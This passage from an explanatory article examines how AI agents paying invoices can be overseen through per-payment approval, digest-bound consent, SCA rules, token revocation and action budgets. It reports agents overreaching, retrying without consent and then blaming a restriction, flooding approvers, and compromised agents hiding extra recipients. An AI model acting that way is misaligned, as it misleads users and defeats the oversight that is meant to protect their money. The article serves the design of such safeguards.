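2. The identity provider checks the software's own credential and returns a reference number for the request.
3. It sends a prompt to Dana's phone.
4. Dana reads the prompt, proves her identity on the phone and approves or refuses.
5. If she approves, the software obtains a token.

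South describes three ways for the software to learn the result. In poll mode, the software checks with the identity provider at intervals. In ping mode, the identity provider notifies the software that a decision is ready, and in push mode, the provider sends the full result. The agent can work on other invoices while it waits, so South considers CIBA well suited to agents that work for hours after the original instruction.

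This arrangement meets the independence condition as long as the agent can't operate the phone, but it doesn't automatically meet the condition about the exact action. South recommends using the binding message to give Dana context about the request, but the agent's software writes that message. If the software sends "Invoice 1183, Hartley Paper, £412" and then uses the resulting token to pay someone else, Dana won't have approved the actual payment, even though the phone worked correctly. Kodathala and colleagues call this kind of prompt a narrated card. They note that one can combine CIBA with Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that puts the details of a request in structured fields. The bank can check a later payment against these fields, which it can't easily do with a sentence.

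### Binding an approval to one payment

The reference system that Kodathala and colleagues built shows what a tighter link requires. A gateway on a separate machine handles every consequential action, and the agent can't reach it except by submitting requests. When Dana's agent submits a payment, the gateway writes it in a fixed format and computes a digest, a short string that for practical purposes changes whenever the payment does. It shows Dana a card made from that same record. A passkey on her phone signs a value that commits to the digest, and the gateway executes only the payment it has stored. In outline:

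```
effect  = payee, account number, amount, invoice reference
digest  = SHA-256(effect in a fixed format)
execute only if
    the digest matches the one Dana signed
    and the approval has not expired
    and nobody has used the approval before
```

If the agent changes one digit of the account number, the digest no longer matches and Dana's signature does not approve the new payment. The phone's passkey signs the digest but doesn't display it, so Dana has to rely on the page to show the payment accurately. The gateway, never the agent, must therefore produce the card.

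In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) breaks the same aim into four conditions. A trusted component must produce the description from the real action. The description must include the facts that matter for security. The description and the person's answer must travel over a channel that the agent can't alter or use to answer in the person's place. No other action may execute under that approval.

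Weng's prototype shows how hard the condition about security facts is to meet for an agent that runs commands on a computer. It decodes a command and either describes its effects, passes it as harmless or marks it "uninspectable", which forces a prompt. On 1,330 documented ways to abuse ordinary programs, it let 10.0% through without a warning. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87.0% uninspectable. A longer list of trusted programs would reduce prompts but let more commands through without a warning. Nobody tested the prototype on people, and it depends on a secure channel and a barrier that stops the agent from acting in any other way, but implements neither.

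A bank transfer is much easier to check because Dana can read its payee, account number, amount and reference. Binding should therefore work considerably better for her payments than for a coding agent's commands.

The choice of fields in the digest still matters. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls it "stale consent" when an approved request stays the same but its effect changes because something else changed. If Dana approves "pay supplier 17" and someone edits supplier 17's account number before the bank executes the request, the request still matches her approval. The paper's remedy includes a dry run of risky actions, so that the person approves the resulting effect. In this example, Dana's signature has to cover the account number itself.

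The timing of the check also matters. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) deals with agents that pay through a web page, which could alter a hidden field after the user clicks. Its system records the approved recipient and amount and compares them with the request just before it leaves the browser, because a check made only before the click would miss such a change.

### A failed booking that used up a confirmation

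A single-use approval protects against repetition but leaves open what counts as a use. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns a company's written policy into rules and checks each of an agent's actions against them. In a simulated airline's customer service, one rule says that before changing a booking, the agent must list the details of the change and get an explicit yes from the customer.

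The customer, played by a language model, confirmed a booking. The agent submitted it, and the booking system rejected it because of a data format error. The agent then tried again without telling the customer, and the gate blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation. The agent could have asked the customer to confirm again, but it apologized, blamed a system restriction and transferred the customer to a human.

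Yu and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a retry is a new event that needs its own authorization, because an agent that retries on its own can drift far from what the customer approved. The obvious objection is that the customer had already agreed and nothing had yet happened. Binding the approval to a digest might resolve this, but only if the digest covered just the flight, passenger and price, and not the formatting. The first request failed because of its format, so a successful retry presumably had to differ from it, and a strict digest would have blocked any retry that differed.

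Single-use approvals could also prevent duplicate payments. When a payment request fails, the agent may not know whether the bank executed it before the error occurred. With a single-use approval, the agent must ask Dana again before retrying. She has to answer another prompt, but she can check the account first.

In the same tests without the gate, 66.3% of the agent's changes to the airline's database broke at least one clause of the policy when the policy was read as requiring a separate confirmation for each change. The share was 36.8% when one confirmation could cover several changes. With the gate, it was 2.6% on the stricter reading. The benchmark used a simulated customer, so it doesn't measure how much patience real travellers would have with the rule.

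### When software ignores the answer

Binding also assumes that the software around the agent carries out the decision. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) checked whether approval leads to the action and whether refusal stops it. Of 300 paired approvals, seven never led to a finished action. More seriously, four publicly shared workflows for n8n, a tool for building automations, carried out the protected action after the person had clicked "Reject". These four cases don't establish how common the fault is.

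Kodathala and colleagues audited ten programs that run agents and judged that none produced an approval record that an outside party could verify. In four of the eight programs where they could test the link between approval and execution, the action could still change after a person approved it. If Dana's firm later disputed a payment, it could use such a program's records to show that somebody clicked "approve", but not to prove what they approved.

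### Forty approvals a day

If everything works and Dana needs 20 seconds to pick up her phone, read a payment and approve it, 40 payments will take her 13 minutes and 20 seconds a day. That is a tolerable amount of time, but it interrupts her 40 times. If she also has to find each invoice to compare account numbers, approval will take much longer, and the agent may not save her enough work to be worth using.

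She could approve the day's payments as a batch. If the prompt shows only "40 payments, £18,600", she needs 20 seconds and checks no payees. The table adds two intermediate arrangements. Its figures are based on her taking five seconds to read each line of a list, and on four payments a day going to a new payee or a changed account number.

| Arrangement | Prompts a day | Dana's time | Payees she can check |
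| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve each payment | 40 | 13 min 20 s | All 40 |
| Approve a total for the batch | 1 | 20 s | None |
| Approve a batch after reading the list | 1 | 3 min 40 s | All 40 |
| Approve only new or changed payees | 4 | 1 min 20 s | The 4 that changed |

Binding works for a batch as well as for a single payment, because the digest can cover the whole list. This guarantees that the bank pays the list Dana approved, though she may have approved it without reading line 27.

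### Approval by habit

The usual objection to these checks is that people who receive many prompts stop reading them. Most measurements of this come from coding agents, which ask programmers for permission to run commands or change files. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most of 15 commercial systems that ask for approval do so for each command or call.

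*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* puts the rate at 97%. A perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so these rates alone aren't evidence of carelessness. Anthropic says that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

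Measuring attention requires knowing which requests were dangerous. In an Anthropic test that met this condition, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to a summary on Hyrax, a software company's blog. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for a feature that replaces most prompts with an automatic classifier, so it had an interest in showing that people do poorly. Even so, the decline within a session is what we would expect if the habit objection is right. The low initial rate suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem, since many testers apparently didn't recognize dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

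If Dana caught bad payments at the testers' average rate, about six in seven of them would still go through. She might do better, since she knows her suppliers and an invoice is easier to judge than a line of code. Nobody appears to have measured how often bookkeepers catch bad payments.

People describe their own behaviour more favourably. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, a figure the researchers consider an underestimate. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

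Some users turn the prompts off altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given enough information for a sensible decision, with some reports involving both problems. The reports don't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, because people rarely report the times it causes no damage.

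### Replies to the habit objection

One response is to ask for approval only above a threshold. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's browser agent Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks entirely. For Dana's bank, a sensible rule would require approval when payments exceed a set amount or a payee changes. The amount should be a running total, since a limit per payment doesn't restrict the sum of many small ones.

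Thresholds can miss harm that isn't visible in any single action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gives an example close to Dana's work. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals, but the agent sends a file that contains more than that. The recipient is approved, the tool is permitted and the file name looks ordinary, so a person asked to approve the email would see no reason to refuse. To catch the problem, a reviewer would need to see the file's contents and the user's original restriction.

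Who sets the threshold also matters. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a scripted day. Eleven of the day's 18 actions served the stated goals, and seven went beyond them, such as an unrequested call to an airport. Participants who could write their own rules in advance blocked less of the overreach than those who approved actions one by one or relied on an automated reviewer. They chose "ask" for most of their rules, which brought the prompts back, and people explicitly approved most of the overreach when it came up. So personal rules don't help much if they only postpone the decision.

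Another reply is to ask users fewer and larger questions. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but it suggests that people do read requests that are rare and substantial. Users also seem to move in this direction as they gain experience. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

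When people are asked to approve fewer actions, software may decide more of them. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Weng cites an independent test in which it missed a substantial share of risky actions, especially when the limits of the task were unclear. A good classifier may well protect Dana's account better than Dana does late in the afternoon. But its decision isn't a second factor, because it gives the bank no evidence that she knows about the payment. A signed mandate would let her state once what the agent may pay. It would record her decision, but it isn't a second factor either, because it wouldn't show that she knows about a particular payment.

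A third reply is to make the prompt clearer. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models as approvers. In one example, the user had asked for a report to be sent to his boss, and a compromised agent added a hidden copy to another address. All 15 models approved the request when shown the agent's own description and refused it when shown a trusted card listing both recipients. Across all the attacks, the models caught 30% with the agent's description and 98% with the trusted card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials.

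This is strong evidence that the missing information matters, but we can infer little from it about tired people, because a language model reads the fortieth card as closely as the first. In the same work, an agent that sent a flood of requests still obtained an approval in 45% to 60% of trials with a simulated human approver. The researchers could test flooding in seven programs, and none of them limited it within a run. A service that uses approvals therefore needs to limit how many requests an agent can make, as well as provide a readable card.

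For Dana, the evidence favours the last row of the table. She would see four prompts a day, each showing a new or changed account number, when she knows something the agent may not. With forty prompts, she would have more chances to catch an error but would probably be less inclined to look.

### Strong customer authentication

European payment law already contains most of these ideas. The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires strong customer authentication when a payer starts an electronic payment, unless an exemption applies. Strong customer authentication uses at least two factors drawn from knowledge, possession and inherence (something the person is, such as a fingerprint). The factors must be independent, so that a breach of one doesn't compromise the others.

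The European Commission's 2018 technical standards also require "dynamic linking" for remote payments. As Kodathala and colleagues summarize the rule, the payer must see the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be linked to both, and any change to either must invalidate the code. For a batch, the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees. A prompt that showed Dana only "40 payments, £18,600" would not comply, because it omits the payees.

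The directive and the standards have no separate category for payments started by AI agents. They refer to payers and to the banks and other companies that provide payment services. If Dana's agent prepares a payment and she approves it on her phone after seeing the payee and amount, the ordinary rules fit fairly well. If the agent enters her password and reads the code from her mailbox, the bank may receive two correct factors, but they are no longer independent and she hasn't seen the payment. Dana also has a duty to take reasonable steps to keep her security credentials safe. The directive doesn't specify whether giving them to an agent breaches that duty, though a bank could reasonably argue that it does.

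The exemptions allow agents to work with fewer approvals. A bank may skip strong authentication for payees on a list of trusted beneficiaries, but the payer must authenticate to create or change the list. That comes close to asking Dana only about new payees. Another exemption covers repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. Companies can also use dedicated corporate payment systems without strong authentication if the national authority is satisfied that the systems are equally secure. A firm that wants software to pay suppliers unattended would do better with such a system than with a bookkeeper's login.

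A company that starts payments from customers' accounts at other institutions may need a licence as a payment initiation service. The directive lets such a service rely on the bank's own authentication of the customer, so using one doesn't in itself remove the check. The UK kept very similar requirements when it left the EU. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, which will replace much of the directive after a transition period.

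## How quickly revocation takes effect

Dana stops only one payment when she refuses an approval. To stop the agent altogether, she or her firm has to revoke its credential before it expires. An administrator can do this with one click, but the agent may keep its access for a fraction of a second to more than an hour afterwards.

### What revocation ends

Several other events resemble revocation but have different effects. A token expires at a time the identity provider set when issuing it. Signing out usually ends a session in one browser, so Dana can sign out on her laptop without affecting her agent's OAuth token. A password change blocks new sign-ins with the old password, but services differ on whether it also ends open sessions, and static API keys normally keep working. Suspending an account blocks everyone who uses it, so if the agent works through Dana's account, she loses access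 too.

Revocation can also be incomplete. If an administrator cancels only the agent's access token, the agent's software can use its refresh token to get another access token. If the administrator cancels only the refresh token, the agent can't get new access tokens but can keep using the current one until it expires.

South separates revocation from de-provisioning, which permanently removes an agent's identity and permissions from every connected system. An agent that has lost only its credentials may still be registered, and somebody could use that registration to get the agent new credentials. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends four states for an agent: registered, active, suspended and retired, so that a firm can retire an agent and keep the records of what it did.

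### Why a revoked token can still work

Many identity providers sign the access tokens they issue. When the agent's payment request arrives, the bank checks the signature with the provider's public key. It also reads the token's fields to confirm that the token is meant for this bank, covers payments and hasn't expired. The bank can do all of this without contacting the provider.

Revocation changes a record in the provider's database but not the token in the agent's memory. The token still has a correct signature, so a bank that checks only the token will accept it until it expires. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, conclude that revoking a token is extremely hard or even impossible if the recipient validates it entirely offline.

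*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) describes a token as a copy of a permission as it stood when the provider issued the token. Computers with several processors have a similar problem. Each processor keeps its own copy of parts of the memory, and when one processor changes the original, the others must discard their copies. Revoking a permission is like changing the original, and it leaves agents holding outdated copies in the form of tokens. The analogy is useful because hardware designers have long compared ways to discard outdated copies, each with its own delay and overhead.

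The delay matters more for an agent than for a person because an agent can make more requests in the same time. Parakhin assumes that a person makes about one request a second, so a 60-second delay allows 60 requests. At 100 requests a second the same delay allows 6,000, and at 10,000 a second, which a large cloud deployment can reach, it allows 600,000. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to where it gets the most clicks. That one instruction could lead to hundreds of calls within seconds.

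### Shorter lifetimes

The simplest remedy is to issue tokens that expire sooner. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest a lifetime of about five minutes. The agent must then keep requesting new tokens from the identity provider, which won't issue one if the grant has been revoked. The bank's software doesn't have to change.

But every renewal takes time, and if the identity provider is down for longer than a token lasts, every agent that depends on it stops. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* reports that the company tried shorter lifetimes, which made its services worse to use and less reliable without eliminating the risk. Microsoft notes that its access tokens last an hour by default, so Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, could take up to an hour to react when somebody deletes a user's account.

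### Asking the issuer

The bank could instead ask the identity provider about each token it receives. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015) defines the standard way to do this. The bank sends the token to a designated address at the provider, which replies with information about it, including whether it is active. Under the standard, each provider defines "active" for itself, but the term usually means that the provider issued the token, the token has not expired or been revoked, and the service asking may accept it.

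If the bank checks with the provider that a credential is still valid before accepting each request, a revocation takes effect at the next request. Each check adds a trip across the network, but Subramanian and Sengupta consider the extra delay acceptable in most cases. The provider must also be able to handle a check for every request the bank receives. The bank needs a rule for when the provider doesn't answer, since refusing the request stops legitimate work and accepting it could let a revoked credential through.

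Services can reduce the load by storing each answer for a while. *Token Introspection Endpoint*, a guide for developers, warns that this trades security for performance. If the bank reuses an answer for 30 seconds, a revoked token can work for up to 30 seconds after it is revoked.

Another OAuth standard, RFC 7009, covers messages in the opposite direction, from a program to the identity provider. It defines a revocation endpoint, an address where the program can send a token to be cancelled. This helps when an agent finishes its task early and its software returns the token. It helps less when somebody has hijacked the agent, because the hijacker has no reason to have the token cancelled. The endpoint also doesn't ensure that the bank finds out about the cancellation. According to *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026), the standard itself states that some servers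 may learn of a revocation later than others.

### Pushed notices

An identity provider can also notify services as soon as something changes. Two OpenID Foundation specifications cover this. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one system sends signed notices about security events to another, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines particular events, such as the end of a session. If Dana's bank and its identity provider supported both, a revocation would work as follows.

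1. An administrator revokes the agent's access, and the identity provider records this.
2. The provider sends the bank a signed notice, or the bank collects it the next time it polls for notices.
3. The bank checks the signature, acknowledges the notice and stores it.
4. The bank's servers add a block for that session.
5. When the agent next presents its token, the bank refuses it, even though the signature and expiry time are still good.

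The bank no longer needs to ask about every request, but it has to maintain the connection and keep a record of revocations. The agent's software also has to change, because programs usually keep using a token until it expires. They need a special signal that the service has rejected the token early and that they should go back to the identity provider.

The best-documented large deployment is Microsoft's, which has been generally available since January 2022, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). Events that trigger a notice include a disabled account, a changed password and an administrator revoking all of a user's refresh tokens. Microsoft aims for a near-real-time response but warns that it may take up to 15 minutes. Changes to access policies or group membership can take up to a day, so an administrator who removes Dana from the group that may pay suppliers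 should also revoke her sessions. The quick response doesn't cover guest accounts, and only some combinations of programs and services support it.

These notices originally concerned human users. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that programs with their own identity in Entra can now lose access to Microsoft Graph, the company's main programming interface, within minutes of being disabled or flagged as high-risk. The program has to support the feature, which also has scope and licensing limits.

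Because Microsoft relies on notices, it lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours. Microsoft says this makes applications more stable without weakening security. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) objects that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. The objection seems right, because if a notice never arrives, a revoked token keeps working until it expires, which could take up to 28 hours.

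Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a revocation notice reaches a receiver but not its gateways, the checkpoints that decide whether an agent's call may reach a tool. They ran an identity server that sent notices to two receivers, each serving four gateways, and then blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored every revocation, but its gateways kept accepting calls. In each of 30 trials, 112 of 225 calls got through, and all 112 changed a file or a database. No calls got through before the researchers blocked the link or after they restored it, and a second run on newly built machines gave identical numbers.

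The figure of 112 comes from how the researchers divided the calls between gateways, so it doesn't measure how often such faults occur. But the result does show that an identity provider can correctly report delivering a notice while half the gateways still accept the token. Polling wouldn't have fixed this fault, because the provider stops listing a notice once a receiver has acknowledged it. Liu and colleagues would call a revocation complete only when every gateway has confirmed the block and separate records show that no further calls took effect during a set period.

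Revocation can take effect in under a second when everything works. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) connected a decoy server to a gateway so that any attempt to sign in to the decoy revoked the client's access. The gateway refused the client's next request at most 303 milliseconds after the sign-in attempt began. This was a single observation in a small laboratory setup, and an earlier version took 266 milliseconds.

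### Action budgets

All of these remedies limit how long a revoked token works, while an action budget limits how much the agent can do with it. The identity provider issues a credential that is valid for a fixed number of operations, after which the agent must renew it. South recommends such limits because nobody can yet guarantee that a revocation will promptly reach every system that matters.

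Parakhin gives a short proof that the limit doesn't depend on speed. If an agent has a budget of n operations and has used k when the administrator revokes its access, it can perform at most n − k more before it has to renew, and the provider then refuses. A faster agent reaches the refusal sooner but can't do more before it. Throttling, by contrast, slows an agent down but leaves it with a working credential.

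He then compares the budget with three other methods, using v for the agent's speed. The simulation measures time in ticks, which can stand for any unit, and its agent calls a customer database 100 times per tick.

| Method | Most operations possible after revocation | Setting in the simulation | Simulated operations after revocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expiring token | v × lifetime | 60-tick lifetime | 6,000 |
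| Check on use | v × (network delay + time between checks) | A check every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Pushed invalidation | v × network delay | 5-tick delay | 500 |
| Action budget | n | 50 operations | 50 |

"Check on use" here means rechecking the agent's permission every 23 ticks, so it resembles a service that caches the issuer's responses. Revocation would take effect much sooner in a service that queried the issuer before every request.

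Parakhin works for Okta, a company that sells identity services, and his results come from a simulation, not a real system. With the agent's speed fixed, the simulation mostly repeats the multiplication in the second column, which is why ten runs gave identical results. The row for periodic checks doesn't quite match, however, because the formula gives 2,800 with the scenario's five-tick network delay. Parakhin gets his exact match of 2,400 by using a delay of one tick.

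The budget has no such advantage when agents are slow. In a second scenario, ten agents at a bank each had a 50% chance of acting in any tick. On average, 14.9 operations followed revocation with pushed invalidation, 29.9 with expiring tokens, 32.3 with budgets and 35.3 with periodic checks. The timing favored expiring tokens, since they lasted 120 ticks and the revocation came at tick 100. The budget of 60 was also too large to matter much at that speed.

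### Dana's agent at five requests a second

Suppose Dana's agent malfunctions and sends the bank five requests a second. Its tokens last ten minutes, and the bank checks only their signatures and fields. If an administrator revokes access just after the agent renews its token, the bank can still accept up to 5 × 600 = 3,000 requests. If the revocation comes at a random moment, half the token's lifetime remains on average, which allows 1,500 requests.

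An agent with a budget of 50 requests could make at most 50. If it has three helper agents with separate budgets of 50, they could make 150 requests between them. A shared budget would limit the total to 50, but Zhou and Zhang point out that the system must then check the remaining budget and reserve part of it in a single step. Otherwise, two helpers could both claim the last request.

The table applies the same speed to other delays.

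| How the access ends | Longest delay | Requests at five a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic cut-off in Ghifiardi's laboratory | 303 milliseconds | 2 |
| Five-minute token expires | 5 minutes | 1,500 |
| Notice from Microsoft Entra arrives | 15 minutes | 4,500 |
| Default Entra token expires | 1 hour | 18,000 |
| 28-hour Entra token expires because no notice arrived | 28 hours | 504,000 |

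If Microsoft's pushed revocation notice arrives as late as it can, an agent could make more requests before losing access than it could with a ten-minute token and no notices. Most notices presumably arrive much sooner, but a firm that wants a guarantee has to plan for the longest delay.

The budget also adds overhead. At five requests a second, the agent uses up 50 operations in ten seconds, so it must renew 360 times an hour instead of six. Parakhin puts the overhead at 2% of operations for a budget of 50 and 10% for a budget of ten. A ten-second token would need just as many renewals and give the same limit of 50 at this speed. But if the agent sped up to 100 requests a second, the ten-second token would allow 1,000 requests, while the budget would still allow only 50.

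With payments, the problem is the reverse. Dana's agent normally makes 40 a day, so a budget of 50 payments would last into the next day, and the agent could keep paying suppliers long after an administrator revoked its access. In an eight-hour day it makes one payment every 12 minutes, so a ten-minute token would usually allow one more payment at most. The sensible design is to use both limits and end the credential when it reaches either one:

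operations after revocation ≤ the smaller of n and v × lifetime

In the simulation, each agent tracks its own remaining operations and asks for renewal when it runs out. A hijacked agent could ignore that rule, so a real service would have to keep the count itself. If the service runs on many servers, they need a shared counter, and a service that checks a shared counter on every request could also check for revocations there. Budgets are therefore most useful when the service can count locally but can't get quick, reliable revocation updates from the identity provider.

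### Counting operations and counting harm

A limit of 50 operations is reassuring only if no single operation can do much damage. One transfer to a thief could cost Dana's firm more than a thousand requests to read old statements would. Parakhin acknowledges that his bound limits the number of operations, not their effect, and that an adversary could choose the most harmful 50.

The count also depends on what the service treats as one operation. If the bank counts a file of 40 payments as one operation, a budget of 50 operations permits 2,000 payments. One request to export a mailbox can reveal as much as thousands of requests for individual messages.

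A service could set a separate limit for each kind of action. Dana's agent might be allowed 500 reads and five payments per credential, with a cap on the total value of the payments, and no authority to change a supplier's account number. The bank would have to judge how harmful each action is, which it wouldn't need to do if it only counted actions. But banks already set limits on transfers, and a rough judgment is better than treating a balance check and a transfer as equal.

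Parakhin proposes pushed invalidation for financial operations and budgets for high-speed programs. He also recommends against giving a credential limited only by time to any agent that performs more than about ten operations a second. He doesn't derive that threshold, and Dana's malfunctioning agent would stay below it while sending 3,000 requests after revocation. For payments, it is probably better to check with the issuer every time. Forty extra checks a day would add almost no work for the bank, and a revoked agent couldn't start another payment. The methods that need fewer checks with the issuer can then cover the far more numerous reads.

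### The time before anyone revokes

All these figures are measured from when somebody revokes access, but the harm starts earlier. If the agent malfunctions as Dana leaves for a 40-minute lunch, it can send 12,000 requests before she returns. With a ten-minute token, it can send up to 3,000 more after she revokes access, for a total of 15,000. A budget of 50 requests would cut that total by about a fifth, to 12,050, but faster detection would cut it much more.

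A firm usually knows in advance when an employee will leave, but an agent's access can need revoking for reasons the personnel department would not see. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists several, including a finished or cancelled task, a change of model or instructions, a leaked credential, tampering with the agent's memory and an unusual pattern of calls. An agent may also gain access to a new tool without anyone installing new software, so the paper recommends reapproving the agent when that happens.

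Software can watch for some of these signs. In a third scenario from Parakhin, an agent starts making 12 calls per tick, which lowers its trust score until the system automatically revokes its access. On average, the agent completed 10.8 operations after revocation with periodic checks, 16.0 with a budget of 100 and 108 with pushed invalidation. The pushed notices took ten ticks to arrive, while the periodic checks happened to come sooner. With expiring tokens the average was 2,950.8, but the tokens lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation ended after 300, so none expired. The timings imply that the system took about four ticks to revoke access after the burst began. The agent would have made nearly 50 calls in that time, more than the 16.0 that followed revocation with the budget, and the simulation doesn't count those earlier calls as unauthorized.

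Ghifiardi measured detection with real language models by planting a fake credential where an intruder would look for one. Three agents tried to use the fake credential 39, 54 and 59 seconds after receiving it, and immediately lost their access. At five requests a second, an agent could make between 195 and 295 requests in that time. In another run, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key tried the planted one instead and lost its access too. The system restored access after 15 minutes, which limits the harm from such a mistake but also gives a real intruder another chance unless somebody has investigated the alarm by then.

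## What continues after revocation

Revoking an agent's access quickly doesn't determine what happens to work it has already started. Suppose that by 3:20 p.m. Dana's agent has sent the bank all 40 of the day's transfers. The bank has paid 27, and 12 are queued for the 4:00 payment run. The request for the last one timed out, so nobody knows whether the bank accepted it. Dana notices something odd, revokes the agent's access, and sees a confirmation on the screen.

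### What the message can mean

The revocation message may mean only that the bank will accept no new requests made with the agent's credential. It may also mean that credentials derived from that one no longer work, that queued work has stopped, or that someone has reversed the effects already produced. None of these four conditions guarantees the next.

| What is true | What can still happen |
| --- | --- |
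| The bank accepts no new request with the agent's credential | A helper program pays a supplier with a token it got through the agent |
| Derived credentials no longer work either | At four o'clock the bank pays the 12 transfers in its queue |
| Nothing is waiting in any queue | The 27 suppliers keep their money, including anyone the agent paid by mistake |
| All 27 suppliers have returned the money | The agent's operator still has the bank statements that the agent downloaded |

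Short token lifetimes, pushed notices and action budgets all limit new requests. They do little about the rest of the table.

### Helpers with their own credentials

Dana's agent may use a helper to check suppliers' tax numbers, and obtain a separate token for the helper through token exchange. A service that checks only the signature and fields of the helper's token will keep accepting it after the identity provider revokes the agent's token. To prevent this, the identity provider has to record which tokens were derived from the agent's token and revoke them as well, or the service has to check the whole chain of tokens each time the helper's token is used.

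Cancelling everything further down the chain works well if each helper has a single source of authority. But suppose the tax helper also works for an agent that belongs to Omar, a colleague in purchasing. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat each delegation as an arrow in a graph that starts from a trusted source, or root. A program has authority as long as at least one unbroken route leads to it from a root. Revoking one arrow should then take authority from exactly these programs:

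programs reachable before − programs reachable without that arrow

If Dana withdraws her grant, the tax helper still has authority through Omar's agent, and so do the programs below it. A system that cancels everything below Dana's agent would stop the helper and interrupt Omar's work. A system can also cancel too little when a chain crosses between firms. If the tax helper had only Dana's grant and had passed work to another company's program, both should lose authority when she withdraws it, but a cancellation limited to Dana's firm's records would miss the outside program.

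The researchers compared these rules on workflows built with LangGraph, a toolkit for connecting several agents. In 320 withdrawals where a helper had a second source of authority, their rule kept the helper every time, while the full cascade always removed it. A cascade confined to one organization missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed an organizational boundary. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the rule under test also defined the correct answer and the totals include 20 runs of each workflow setup. They do show that shared helpers arise easily, since 13 of the 25 setups had one.

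When several grants are withdrawn at once, the system has to remove all of them before it checks which programs are still reachable through the remaining grants. Suppose Dana and Omar both withdraw at 3:20. If the system considers each withdrawal alone, it finds each time that the helper still has the other grant, so the helper keeps its authority although nobody now supports it. When the researchers withdrew two to four grants at once in random graphs, checking each withdrawal alone missed at least one program about 21% of the time.

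The rule assumes that one grant is enough. If the helper needs approval from both Dana and Omar, it should stop when it loses either one. The rule also does not cover jobs that the helper accepted from Dana's agent before 3:20, which may still be on its list.

### Stopping everything that descends from one grant

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a procedure for those jobs. For Dana, it would work roughly as follows.

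1. The identity provider permanently retires her grant and issues nothing more under it. Zhu and Wang call this the cut.
2. Each service where the agent's work could have an effect sets a fence, a recorded moment after which it rejects any attempt under the retired grant, even one scheduled earlier.
3. Each service issues a receipt for every action that it accepted before its fence and that was still open at the cut or came in after it.
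4. The services match every message sent with a message received or rejected. Otherwise a sender could report an empty outbox just before sending, and a receiver an empty inbox just before the message arrives. Both reports would be true, yet work would remain.
5. A job may continue under another sufficient grant, but only after a new authorization decision moves that exact job to it. The tax helper can't finish Dana's job just because it also works for Omar.
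6. A checker certifies that work under the grant has stopped if all the records agree. If it finds live work, it reports that. If evidence is missing, it reports that the result is indeterminate, and no timeout turns this into success.

A small experiment shows why the cut needs a fence. A worker program scheduled a mock effect before anybody intervened. When the controller only cancelled the task, the worker acknowledged the cancellation, but the effect still went through in both runs. It also went through in the single run with a cut but no fence. When the cut and the fence were used together, the service rejected the effect in both runs. All 17 scenarios came out as expected, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 deliberately altered records. Everything ran locally without a real bank, queue or agent platform, so the tests support the logic of the procedure but don't establish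 that such services would supply the evidence the procedure needs.

That evidence requires a complete list of the services and channels that the agent's work can reach, and each of them must be able to set a fence and report what it accepted. If one service can't do this, the whole result is indeterminate.

The certificate also depends on when an effect is considered to begin. Zhu and Wang place that moment at the service's last check of whether the action has authority. If Dana's bank checks authority only when a transfer enters the queue, the 12 transfers had already passed that check by 3:20. The bank could issue 12 receipts and the checker could certify that the agent's authority had ended, but the money would still leave at four o'clock. If the bank checks again at four, the fence stops all 12 transfers.

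### Checking when the effect happens

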